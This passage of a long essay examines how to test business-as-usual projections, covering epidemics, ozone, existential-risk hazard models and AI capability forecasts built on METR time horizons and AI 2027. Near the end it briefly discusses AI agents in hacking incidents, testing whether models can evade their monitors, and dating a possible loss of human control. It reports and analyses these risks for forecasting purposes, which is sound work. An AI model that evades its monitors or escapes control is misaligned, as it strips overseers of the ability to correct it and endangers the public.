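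The method also works worst for warnings. Early rounds included assumptions about masks, distancing and other precautions, but Howerton and colleagues could not score these assumptions because they found no suitable data on compliance. A do-nothing scenario rarely qualifies for scoring because its central assumption fails as soon as people react. It therefore goes untested, though critics may conclude that it failed and defenders that it passed.

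### Comparing places, or the time before a response

Researchers can test a do-nothing projection directly if they find somewhere that did nothing. Unintended Consequences discusses this test for the Y2K problem, using countries that spent little on repairs. If their computers kept working too, the danger was probably smaller than engineers feared. The comparison isn't decisive, because those countries may have relied less on computers or used software that its makers had already repaired for richer customers.

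Places that seem not to have responded to a threat often did. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans without a stay-at-home order avoided shops almost as much as their neighbours with one, so counties without orders don't show what would have happened if people had carried on as normal. No country can serve as a comparison for the ozone layer, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere wherever they are emitted.

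A projection can also be tested against the period before anyone responds. The 2014 Ebola projection was close after one month, which supports its starting growth rate. But early agreement is weak evidence that later months will match. Suppose one epidemic doubles every 20 days and another every 25. After 20 days the slower one is only 13% smaller, a gap that patchy early counts can easily hide. After 120 days the first has grown 64-fold and the second 28-fold. Early data also can't test a process that has not started yet, such as the resource shortage in World3.

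Sometimes there are no good measurements from before people acted. Reconstructions from ozone data suggest that UV levels rose in the 1980s, but there are no high-quality UV measurements from before the early 1990s, when the Montreal Protocol was already in force.

### What to publish in advance

To make all these checks easier, modellers should state each frozen assumption in advance as a number that somebody will measure, and say how long they expect the assumption to stay realistic. "No further response" is hard to check afterwards, whereas "82% of Liberian patients have no effective isolation" is easy.

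Modellers need to publish their code and their year-by-year inputs. To correct the old climate projections, Hausfather and colleagues had to read some of the forcings off printed graphs, and they put their own data and code online. The Scenario Modeling Hub posted its scenario definitions in a public repository, where the teams also submitted their results. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software that a group of modellers has since built so that new projects can collect and evaluate projections in a standard way. Organisers could go further and announce in advance the rule for deciding which scenario came closest, so that nobody can choose it to suit the result.

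Modellers should name an observation that would count against the projection even if people respond to it. Newman and colleagues found that ozone falls roughly in proportion to the amount of chlorine. A projection of the loss at each level of chlorine can still be tested after a treaty cuts emissions, unlike a projection of the loss in 2065. If the projection is a ceiling, any higher value counts against it, as long as the frozen assumptions hold or people are doing more than the run assumed. Ebola cases in Sierra Leone, for example, passed the do-nothing figure during a growing response. Cape Town's officials could have said that, whatever the dams held on 12 April, their Day Zero calculation would be wrong if the dams fell faster than projected in a week when people used no more water than it assumed.

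## Holding a yearly risk constant: projections of human survival

Philosophers and economists make projections of human extinction, although nobody would be left to check one that came true. The simplest kind assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per year or per century that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The catastrophe here is existential, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's potential.

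### The arithmetic of a constant risk

Let h be the chance of catastrophe in each period. Humanity gets through one period with probability 1 − h, through two with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and so on:

chance of surviving n periods = (1 − h)^n

In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%.

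The expected lifetime is the sum of the chances of reaching each period. Humanity is certain to enter the first, enters the second with probability 1 − h, and the third with probability (1 − h)^2. The sum 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)^2 + … equals 1/h, which is six centuries here. The chance of surviving falls below half sooner, after four centuries, because a small chance of surviving much longer raises the average.

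The same arithmetic can be used to estimate risk from past survival. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) describes Ord's argument from this that natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, come to less than 1% a century. At 1% a century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 2 in a billion. A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for asteroids, because human actions don't affect how often they arrive. It is much harder to defend for nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which have existed for less than a century.

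### When survival for ever is possible

Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually. At a risk of one in a million per century, humanity would last 100 million years on average. Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which risk is low and stays low. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, points out that this requires the yearly risk either to keep trending downwards or to be extremely low and roughly stable.

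Suppose the risk starts at 1 in 6 and halves every century. The chance of surviving for ever is then

(1 − 1/6) × (1 − 1/12) × (1 − 1/24) × … ≈ 70%

Most of the danger comes in the first three centuries, which humanity survives with probability 73%.

If the risk falls too slowly, the chance of long-term survival still goes to zero. Suppose the risk is 1/6 in the first century, 1/7 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on towards zero. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × ... × (n + 4)/(n + 5), which cancels to 5/(n + 5). That is 33% after ten centuries, 0.5% after a thousand, and zero in the limit.

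The outcomes differ because the halving risks add up to 1/3, while 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + … grows without limit. As long as no single period brings certain catastrophe, long-run survival has a probability above zero if and only if the risks have a finite sum.

### Ord's estimate and business as usual

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), including his 1 in 6, "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and start taking the risks very seriously. He writes that if he had assumed business as usual, with concern and resources staying where they are today, his estimates "would have been substantially higher". He thought such figures would be misleading because they would overstate the chance that a catastrophe happens.

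Toby Ord compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects humanity to remove before pulling the trigger. Taken literally, this puts the business-as-usual risk at 1 in 3 for the century. If that risk stayed the same every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be under 2%, compared with 16% at a risk of 1 in 6.

So a projection that repeats a 1 in 6 risk every century assumes that people respond strongly enough this century to halve their risk, but never become any safer after that.

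Ord's figure also covers a whole century, and the risk may vary from year to year. A constant risk of about 0.18% a year would give his total of 1 in 6. But Ord attributes much of that total to artificial intelligence, which he puts at 1 in 10. He had in mind systems far more powerful than those of 2020. If most of the danger comes from technology that people have yet to build, the yearly risk starts below 0.18% and later rises above it.

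### Why a richer world might become safer

In an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019) tried to calculate the hazard rate inside a model of the economy. It rises with total consumption C and falls with total spending on safety H:

hazard = constant × C^ε ÷ H^β

Aschenbrenner first keeps the shares of workers and scientists who work on safety fixed. This is a business-as-usual run, but the hazard stays constant only if ε and β are equal. Because both kinds of output grow, the hazard eventually grows at (ε − β) times the growth rate of the economy. If the economy grows by 3% a year, the hazard doubles about every 46 years when ε exceeds β by 0.5, and halves in the same time when β exceeds ε by 0.5, even though the shares working on safety have not changed.

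Aschenbrenner then lets the shares change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) developed the idea in a simpler model, which works as follows.

1. Technology, A, grows at a steady rate g and sets the most that people could consume.
2. A planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning risky products, for example, or by paying for systems that detect pandemics.
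3. The hazard is a constant × A^α × x^β. Better technology raises it, and giving up consumption lowers it.
4. The planner weighs the benefit of a little more consumption against the extra risk of losing the whole future.
5. While people are poor, they gain a lot from consuming more, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard climbs at α times g.
6. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to reduce x, and the hazard eventually falls.

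The turn in step 6 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 and choose the other settings so that a year of life today is worth about four times a person's annual consumption. In a world four times as rich, a year of life would then be worth about ten times annual consumption, while a 1% rise in consumption would bring only half the benefit it does now. The planner, who discounts the future by 2% a year in the example, therefore gives up more and more consumption for safety without caring more about distant generations.

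Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries get richer. In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks a little under 0.2% about 25 years from now. In the long run, consumption grows by 0.8% a year while the hazard falls by 0.4% a year. The hazards have a finite sum, so there is a chance of never suffering a catastrophe, which is about 65%. They chose some of these settings to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

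### When the mechanism fails

If γ is 1 or less, long-run survival is impossible even with the best policy. At exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly, in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, as in the series 1/6, 1/7, 1/8. Below 1, the hazard settles at a positive constant. If γ is 0.5 and the other settings match the simulation, that constant is 0.5% a year, so a catastrophe would come after about 200 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economists' estimates in support of a γ above 1.

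Survival also requires β to exceed α. Otherwise people could not lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety. They would have to keep cutting consumption towards zero, which would itself amount to destroying civilisation.

Technology must also improve fast enough. If it stops improving, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe becomes inevitable, so the constant-hazard run shows what happens in this model when progress halts. Steady improvement that is slower than exponential can also be too slow. With the simulation's settings, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time.

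This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's chances of long-run survival. Faster progress shortens the time people spend at dangerous levels of technology and brings forward the wealth that makes them cautious. In the simulation, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points.

That argument depends on how policy responds. Suppose the hazard is A times x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)^2 because safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

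The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from living with it, as when an experiment goes wrong. A complete halt would then be the safest course. Speeding up experiments makes no difference to the total risk unless policy changes, provided that running them all at once is no riskier than running them one after another. Otherwise, it can raise the total. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that this holds as long as existing technology poses any risk.

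### Thorstad's case against assuming safety

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for a period in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to avoid doing so. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the idea that humanity is in such a period and that the period will end soon.

Thorstad starts by assuming a constant risk. If every century has the same value, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whatever the risk is. At 20% per century, halving this century's risk removes a 10% chance of losing a future worth five centuries, including this one. At 2%, it removes a 1% chance of losing a future worth fifty, so the gain is half a century in both cases. Someone who thinks humanity faces great danger in every century therefore has no more reason to halve this century's risk than an optimist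 has.

The value can be far higher if the danger ends. The table assumes a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards. Thorstad calculated the last column.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through it | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 16 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 8.3 centuries |
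| 10 centuries | 11% | 2.8 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 0.4 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 centuries |

The large values require that the danger end soon and that the risk then drop 200-fold. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting this too weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom would reduce risk so much and so quickly. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people already has a large stake in human survival, and a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to protect humanity.

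Others expect settlements on other planets to make humanity safe. They would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could follow people to Mars. Thorstad accepts that settlements light years apart might be safer, but people could not build them for many millennia.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils but raises three objections to Aschenbrenner's earlier version. First, risk in that model comes from consumption, whereas people who fear AI or engineered diseases blame technology. Second, safety research can itself be dangerous, because a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Third, the model assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although every country would prefer to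 let others pay.

The 2024 model answers the objection about consumption, because better technology raises the hazard directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe the model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It partly answers the objection about safety research, since people can also lower the hazard by banning dangerous products, without inventing anything new. But by assuming that β exceeds α, the model already assumes that safety measures work well enough, and Thorstad's asteroid example is a reason to doubt that in some cases.

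The objection about policy is the most serious, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result. They reply that slowing technology lowers the total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. There are reasons to expect such a failure. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. When the market is large enough, companies keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* similarly argues that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear one another, however rich they become. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner add that societies may fail to act if they hand control to AI before they notice the risk rising.

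The Kuznets curve therefore shows a plausible way risk could fall, but gives little assurance that it will. The world has no planner, and, as in the climate models, governments may respond slowly even when most people want action. Thorstad has softened his view of the hypothesis, which he called "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). In the later paper, he finds the arguments for it inconclusive. He also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger by putting one capable authority in charge of managing it.

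### What the constant-hazard run bounds

The chance of having survived is a single quantity, so the comparison lemma applies to it. If the real hazard per period never exceeds h, the chance of surviving n periods is at least (1 − h)^n, and the expected lifetime is at least 1/h. Both bounds still hold under any response that only makes people safer.

If new dangers raise the yearly risk, a projection that holds it constant can overstate the chance of survival. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the risk rises before it falls. Holding it at today's 0.1% a year gives a 90% chance of surviving the next century, while the simulation gives about 87%. The simulated chance of survival stays below the constant-risk projection for roughly 300 years, then stays above it. To get a floor on survival, one would have to hold the risk at its expected peak, a little under 0.2% a year in this case,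 which would make the floor very low for the distant future.

Uncertainty about the rate also matters, even if the rate is constant. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 3 per century or zero. Humanity is certain to last ten centuries if the risk is zero and has about a 2% chance if it is 1 in 3, so the overall chance is about 51%. Putting the average risk, 1 in 6, into the formula gives only 16%. Using the average always understates long-run survival when the rate is constant but unknown, because most of the chance of lasting that long comes from the cases where the risk is low.

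A constant risk does not set an earliest date for a catastrophe. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, the catastrophe could happen tomorrow, and it is more likely to happen in the first century than in any later one. To set an earliest date, a modeller would have to show that the dangerous technology cannot exist before then.

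## Projecting AI capability when AI speeds up its own development

Ord attributes more than half of this century's risk to advanced AI. Forecasters usually estimate when such AI will exist by extending a trend in what AI can already do. But AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones, so progress in AI affects its own speed, and a simple trend leaves out this feedback.

### Reading a date off a trend

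A forecaster picks a measure of ability, works out how fast it doubles, chooses a level that matters, and calculates when the trend will reach it. The most popular measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time skilled people take to do the task.

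METR describes its current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI model six attempts at every task and fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdko. Those two figures give b a value of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 succeeds 95% of the time only on tasks that take people less than four minutes.

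For models released from 2019 to 2024, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. The latest model on METR's list, added in May 2026, is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 16 hours. METR warned then that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

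Suppose a forecaster starts from 16 hours in May 2026 and asks when AI will complete projects that take a person two years, or about 4,000 working hours. That is eight more doublings. If each takes four months, AI would get there in 32 months, in January 2029. With the old seven-month doublings it would take 56 months, and with three-and-a-half-month doublings 28, so the choice of which years to fit moves the date by more than two years.

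### Disputes over the threshold

A forecaster might pick two years as the threshold because an AI that could handle projects of that length could replace much of an AI company's research staff. Critics doubt that a two-year horizon would imply this. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that reliability is the main weakness of these systems. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts GPT-5's horizon by a factor of five and a half. Applying the same ratio to the two-year threshold adds about two and a half doublings, or ten months at four months each.

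The tasks are also tidier than real work. METR chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and the people it times know no more about the background than a new employee would. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that none of the tasks involve working with others, few penalize mistakes, and METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts much of this, and reports in a summary of its research notes that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's trend therefore does not show when AI will be able to replace most workers.

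Records of how companies use AI support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared OpenAI's data on its own staff's work with extrapolations of METR's trend. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

Even people who agree on the threshold can't be sure how far away it is. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress. Mistakes in the analysis matter less. When METR (2026) corrected one, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, which is little more than a month of progress.

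### When doublings get shorter or longer

A steady trend assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last. If each takes q times as long as the one before, and the first takes D months, then

time for n doublings = D × (1 − q^n) ÷ (1 − q)

The table uses eight doublings, a first doubling of four months and a start in May 2026.

| Each doubling takes | Eight doublings take | Date |
|---|---|---|
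| 10% less time than the last | 23 months | April 2028 |
| The same time | 32 months | January 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | 46 months | March 2030 |

In the first row, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and their total never exceeds 40 months. On paper, AI would therefore complete tasks of any length by September 2029. Von Foerster's population formula reaches infinity at a finite date for the same reason.

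A steady trend that leaves out only a reinforcing loop is a floor on ability, by the same comparison argument that made the SIR run a ceiling. It therefore gives the latest date at which AI could reach a given ability, not the earliest. If the trend also leaves out limits, such as a shortage of chips, it gives neither date.

The trend already includes some of this feedback, because AI helped build the recent models on which METR based its doubling time. Anyone who extends that pace assumes that AI's help will keep growing at whatever rate keeps the pace steady.

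### How strong the loop has to be

A simple model shows what determines whether doublings get shorter. Let A be how much research AI can do in a month, and R the total research done so far. Suppose A grows as R^r, so that each doubling of the total research doubles A r times. If AI does all the research,

dR/dt = A = R^r

Each doubling of A then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.18, each takes 10% less time than the last, and if r is 0.88, each takes 10% more. The three rows of the table therefore correspond to values of r that are close together, and nobody can measure r precisely.

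Research also takes computer time for experiments, so if the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling A may increase research by less than a factor of two. If research grows as A^λ, with λ below 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last only if r × λ is above 1. With λ at 0.5, for example, r has to be above 2. But companies are buying more chips and hiring more people, which can keep progress going even when the feedback loop is too weak to sustain it alone.

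### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff between August and October 2026. METR's report, published in November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with great uncertainty. If the central estimates are right, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period without AI, and AI multiplied that rate by about 1.7.

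The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's finding that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Much of the speed-up appears only in models that Anthropic has not released.

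METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other companies go faster, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

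A doubling of the pace could come from a reinforcing loop or from a single step up, so it doesn't show that the pace will rise again. On the curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the pace doubles in about 20 months. The middle of METR's earlier period is about 22 months before October 2026, so the change is about the size that curve predicts if equal gains on the index correspond to equal numbers of doublings.

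Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from this data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This is another business-as-usual projection, based on a few months of data.

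If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people moved to the remaining 74%, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that this kind of help was the main source of the speed-up, though there were signs that AI working alone would soon matter more.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much AI speeds up research from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In one common economic model, if coding makes up a third of research, eight times as much coding doubles a researcher's output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa found that output more than doubled under every model he considered, but he assumed that a line of code was as useful as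 before. He notes that others at METR disagree.

Better data on the pace of progress came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of models going back to GPT-3.5. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and log-perplexity measures how badly they do it, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

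A projection depends heavily on the choice of slope. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A forecaster starting at 0.76, where OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics, would expect to reach 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate and in nearly three years at the old one.

This is still weak evidence for the loop. Pachocki credits most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI had contributed to the design of the newest models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. The data also cover only the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same log-perplexity, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and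 149 on Anthropic's index of benchmarks in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the progress between them came from later training, which log-perplexity does not measure.

### Evidence for limits

METR's report on Anthropic found no sign that a lack of ideas, data, or chips for training or experiments would stop progress within 12 months. But METR's researchers changed their minds about these limits several times and were not confident in the result. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

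In July 2026 METR tested whether AI could do AI research more cheaply than people. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on labour for each 1% of extra speed, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 gained 1%, and the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

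The test was hard because the models started from code that volunteers had already tuned for two years, and newer models would probably do better. The result is still useful for correcting the impression left by success stories. METR (2026) warns that companies and researchers mostly report the cases in which AI helped, so those cases are a poor guide to AI's overall contribution.

Better algorithms may also matter less than they seem. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of the published methods and data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. AI that is good at inventing methods would have sped up only the smaller of these two gains. However, the experiment was far smaller than a commercial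 training run, and AI can help to filter and write data.

Some of the recent speed-up may be temporary. From 2024 companies put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A company that uses 2% of its computing power for this stage can increase that amount 25-fold by moving chips from other work, but after that the amount can grow no faster than the company's total computing power. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

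The timing supports this explanation for the earlier acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came around the time that models trained to reason step by step arrived, and well before AI led any large share of research. In a separate comparison of four measures, Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions.

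AI is probably speeding up AI research substantially. The evidence doesn't establish whether each improvement will bring a larger one, as runaway growth requires.

### AI 2027's timelines model

The best-known projection to include the loop is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. It is a scenario with two alternative endings. In it, AI becomes a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, meaning it can do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.

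One of the forecasts behind that date started from METR's time horizon, set the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, and simulated many paths from one to the other. In a large share of them, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, as in the first row of the table. AI's growing help with research shortened the doublings further.

Even without AI speeding up its own development, there was a reason to expect each doubling to take less time than the last. Later doublings may require fewer new skills than the early ones, since someone who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one.

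In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer, titotal, went through the forecast's code and objected that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the result. For example, suppose METR had overestimated the starting horizon by a factor of 32, so that there are 13 doublings to go instead of 8. If each doubling takes four months, the threshold arrives 20 months later. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives only 7 months later. The second curve reaches infinity within 40 months from any starting horizon, so the data on current AI make little difference once a forecaster has chosen it.

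The critique also found that the curve fitted past data poorly, and a rough check confirms this. GPT-2, the leading model of early 2019, could do tasks of about two seconds. Reaching 16 hours took about 15 doublings and a little over seven years. If each doubling had been 10% shorter than the last and the latest had taken four months, the same growth would have taken more than eleven years.

A curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 5% less time than the one before fits the history. On that curve, the next eight doublings take about 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after more than six years. But a steady trend that sped up once, in 2024, fits about as well, and METR found that a steady trend fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that goes to infinity.

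The authors accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the forecast, but they kept accelerating growth as a serious possibility. If AI ever becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon becomes infinite on a particular date, which can't happen if the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. This is a good argument that doubling times must eventually shorten if AI is to surpass people, but it does not show that they have already started to, or that 10% is the right rate.

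In December 2025 the group replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model, which predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The time horizon helps determine how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) such an AI needs. The model calculates AI's contribution to research as it runs, and accounts for limited computer time for experiments. It put automated coding about three years later than the April forecast had, mainly because AI helped less with research in the new model before coding was fully automatic.

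Newspapers reported this as the group pushing back the end of the world. In January 2026 the group, AI Futures Project, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. One source of confusion was that the group had thought 2027 the most likely year, but the middle of its range was later.

The new model's results still depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A reader commenting on titotal's critique singled out the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, and another update later that year made them slightly earlier still. Kwa's simplified version of the model, which has eight settings, gave a date of about 2032 for 99% automation of AI research.

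### AI 2027's dates and the record so far

Early results fell short of the scenario. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdko noted that the accelerating curve in the AI 2027 forecast reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. In the scenario, AI also solved 85% of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, by the end of August. GPT-5 solved about 75%.

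AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in February 2026 and put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would take about 35 months, which would be March 2028. The group explained that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025. At the time, METR had not yet published its study finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The group thought AI was helping about as much by late 2025 as it had originally supposed for early 2025.

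By November 2026, the comparison with the scenario had reversed on one measure. According to thezvi, the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. His comparison is loose, because METR compared Anthropic's total pace with its pace in an earlier period, while the scenario compares research with and without AI's help. Measured the scenario's way, METR's central figures give a speed-up of about 1.7 times, not 2. Sceptics also had little warning of the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

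The scenario's main date, March 2027 for the superhuman coder, can't be scored yet. The record so far shows that progress can be well behind a forecast of this kind at one check and ahead of it nine months later. The February grading was therefore not a good reason to treat March 2027 as the earliest possible date.

### What an earliest date would require

A forecaster can turn a trend into a bound on the earliest date if they can defend limits on how fast the feedback loop can go. Suppose they showed that the next doubling must take at least 3.5 months, and each later one at least 80% as long as the one before. Eight doublings would then take at least 14.5 months.

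The projection has to start from the best model anyone has, including unreleased ones. METR's evidence about Anthropic came largely from internal models that the public cannot use. If one of them already has four times the horizon of the best public model, six doublings are left, and the bound falls to just under 13 months. Test scores also show an acceleration late, because a model can be tested only after a company has built it.

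Nobody has defended a limit of this kind. OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall seven times as fast within a few months, and if time horizons changed pace as abruptly, eight doublings would take less than five months. The time it takes to train a model doesn't appear to set a useful minimum, since Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Limits on chips are more promising, because companies can't build factories as fast as they can write code. But to derive a bound from them, a forecaster would have to cap how much research AI could do with existing chips, and past improvements in algorithms make that hard.

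The threshold also has to be one that AI must reach before it can do harm. Neither a two-year time horizon nor an automated coder meets this condition. In 2026 autonomous AI agents were already involved in several high-profile hacking incidents, and OpenAI saw major new cybersecurity abilities appear as log-perplexity fell below 0.8. Pachocki says this connection was not clear in advance. A bound on the date of automated research would not limit when harm of this kind could occur.

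Kaplan proposes measures closer to the danger, such as testing whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. A forecaster could estimate the earliest date when people could lose control of AI by listing the abilities an AI would need for that to happen and testing for each one. The loss of control could come no earlier than the date when AI first passes the last of these tests, provided that every listed ability is necessary and that the tests don't miss abilities a model has but does not show.

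## Adding regulation, public reaction and practical limits to AI projections

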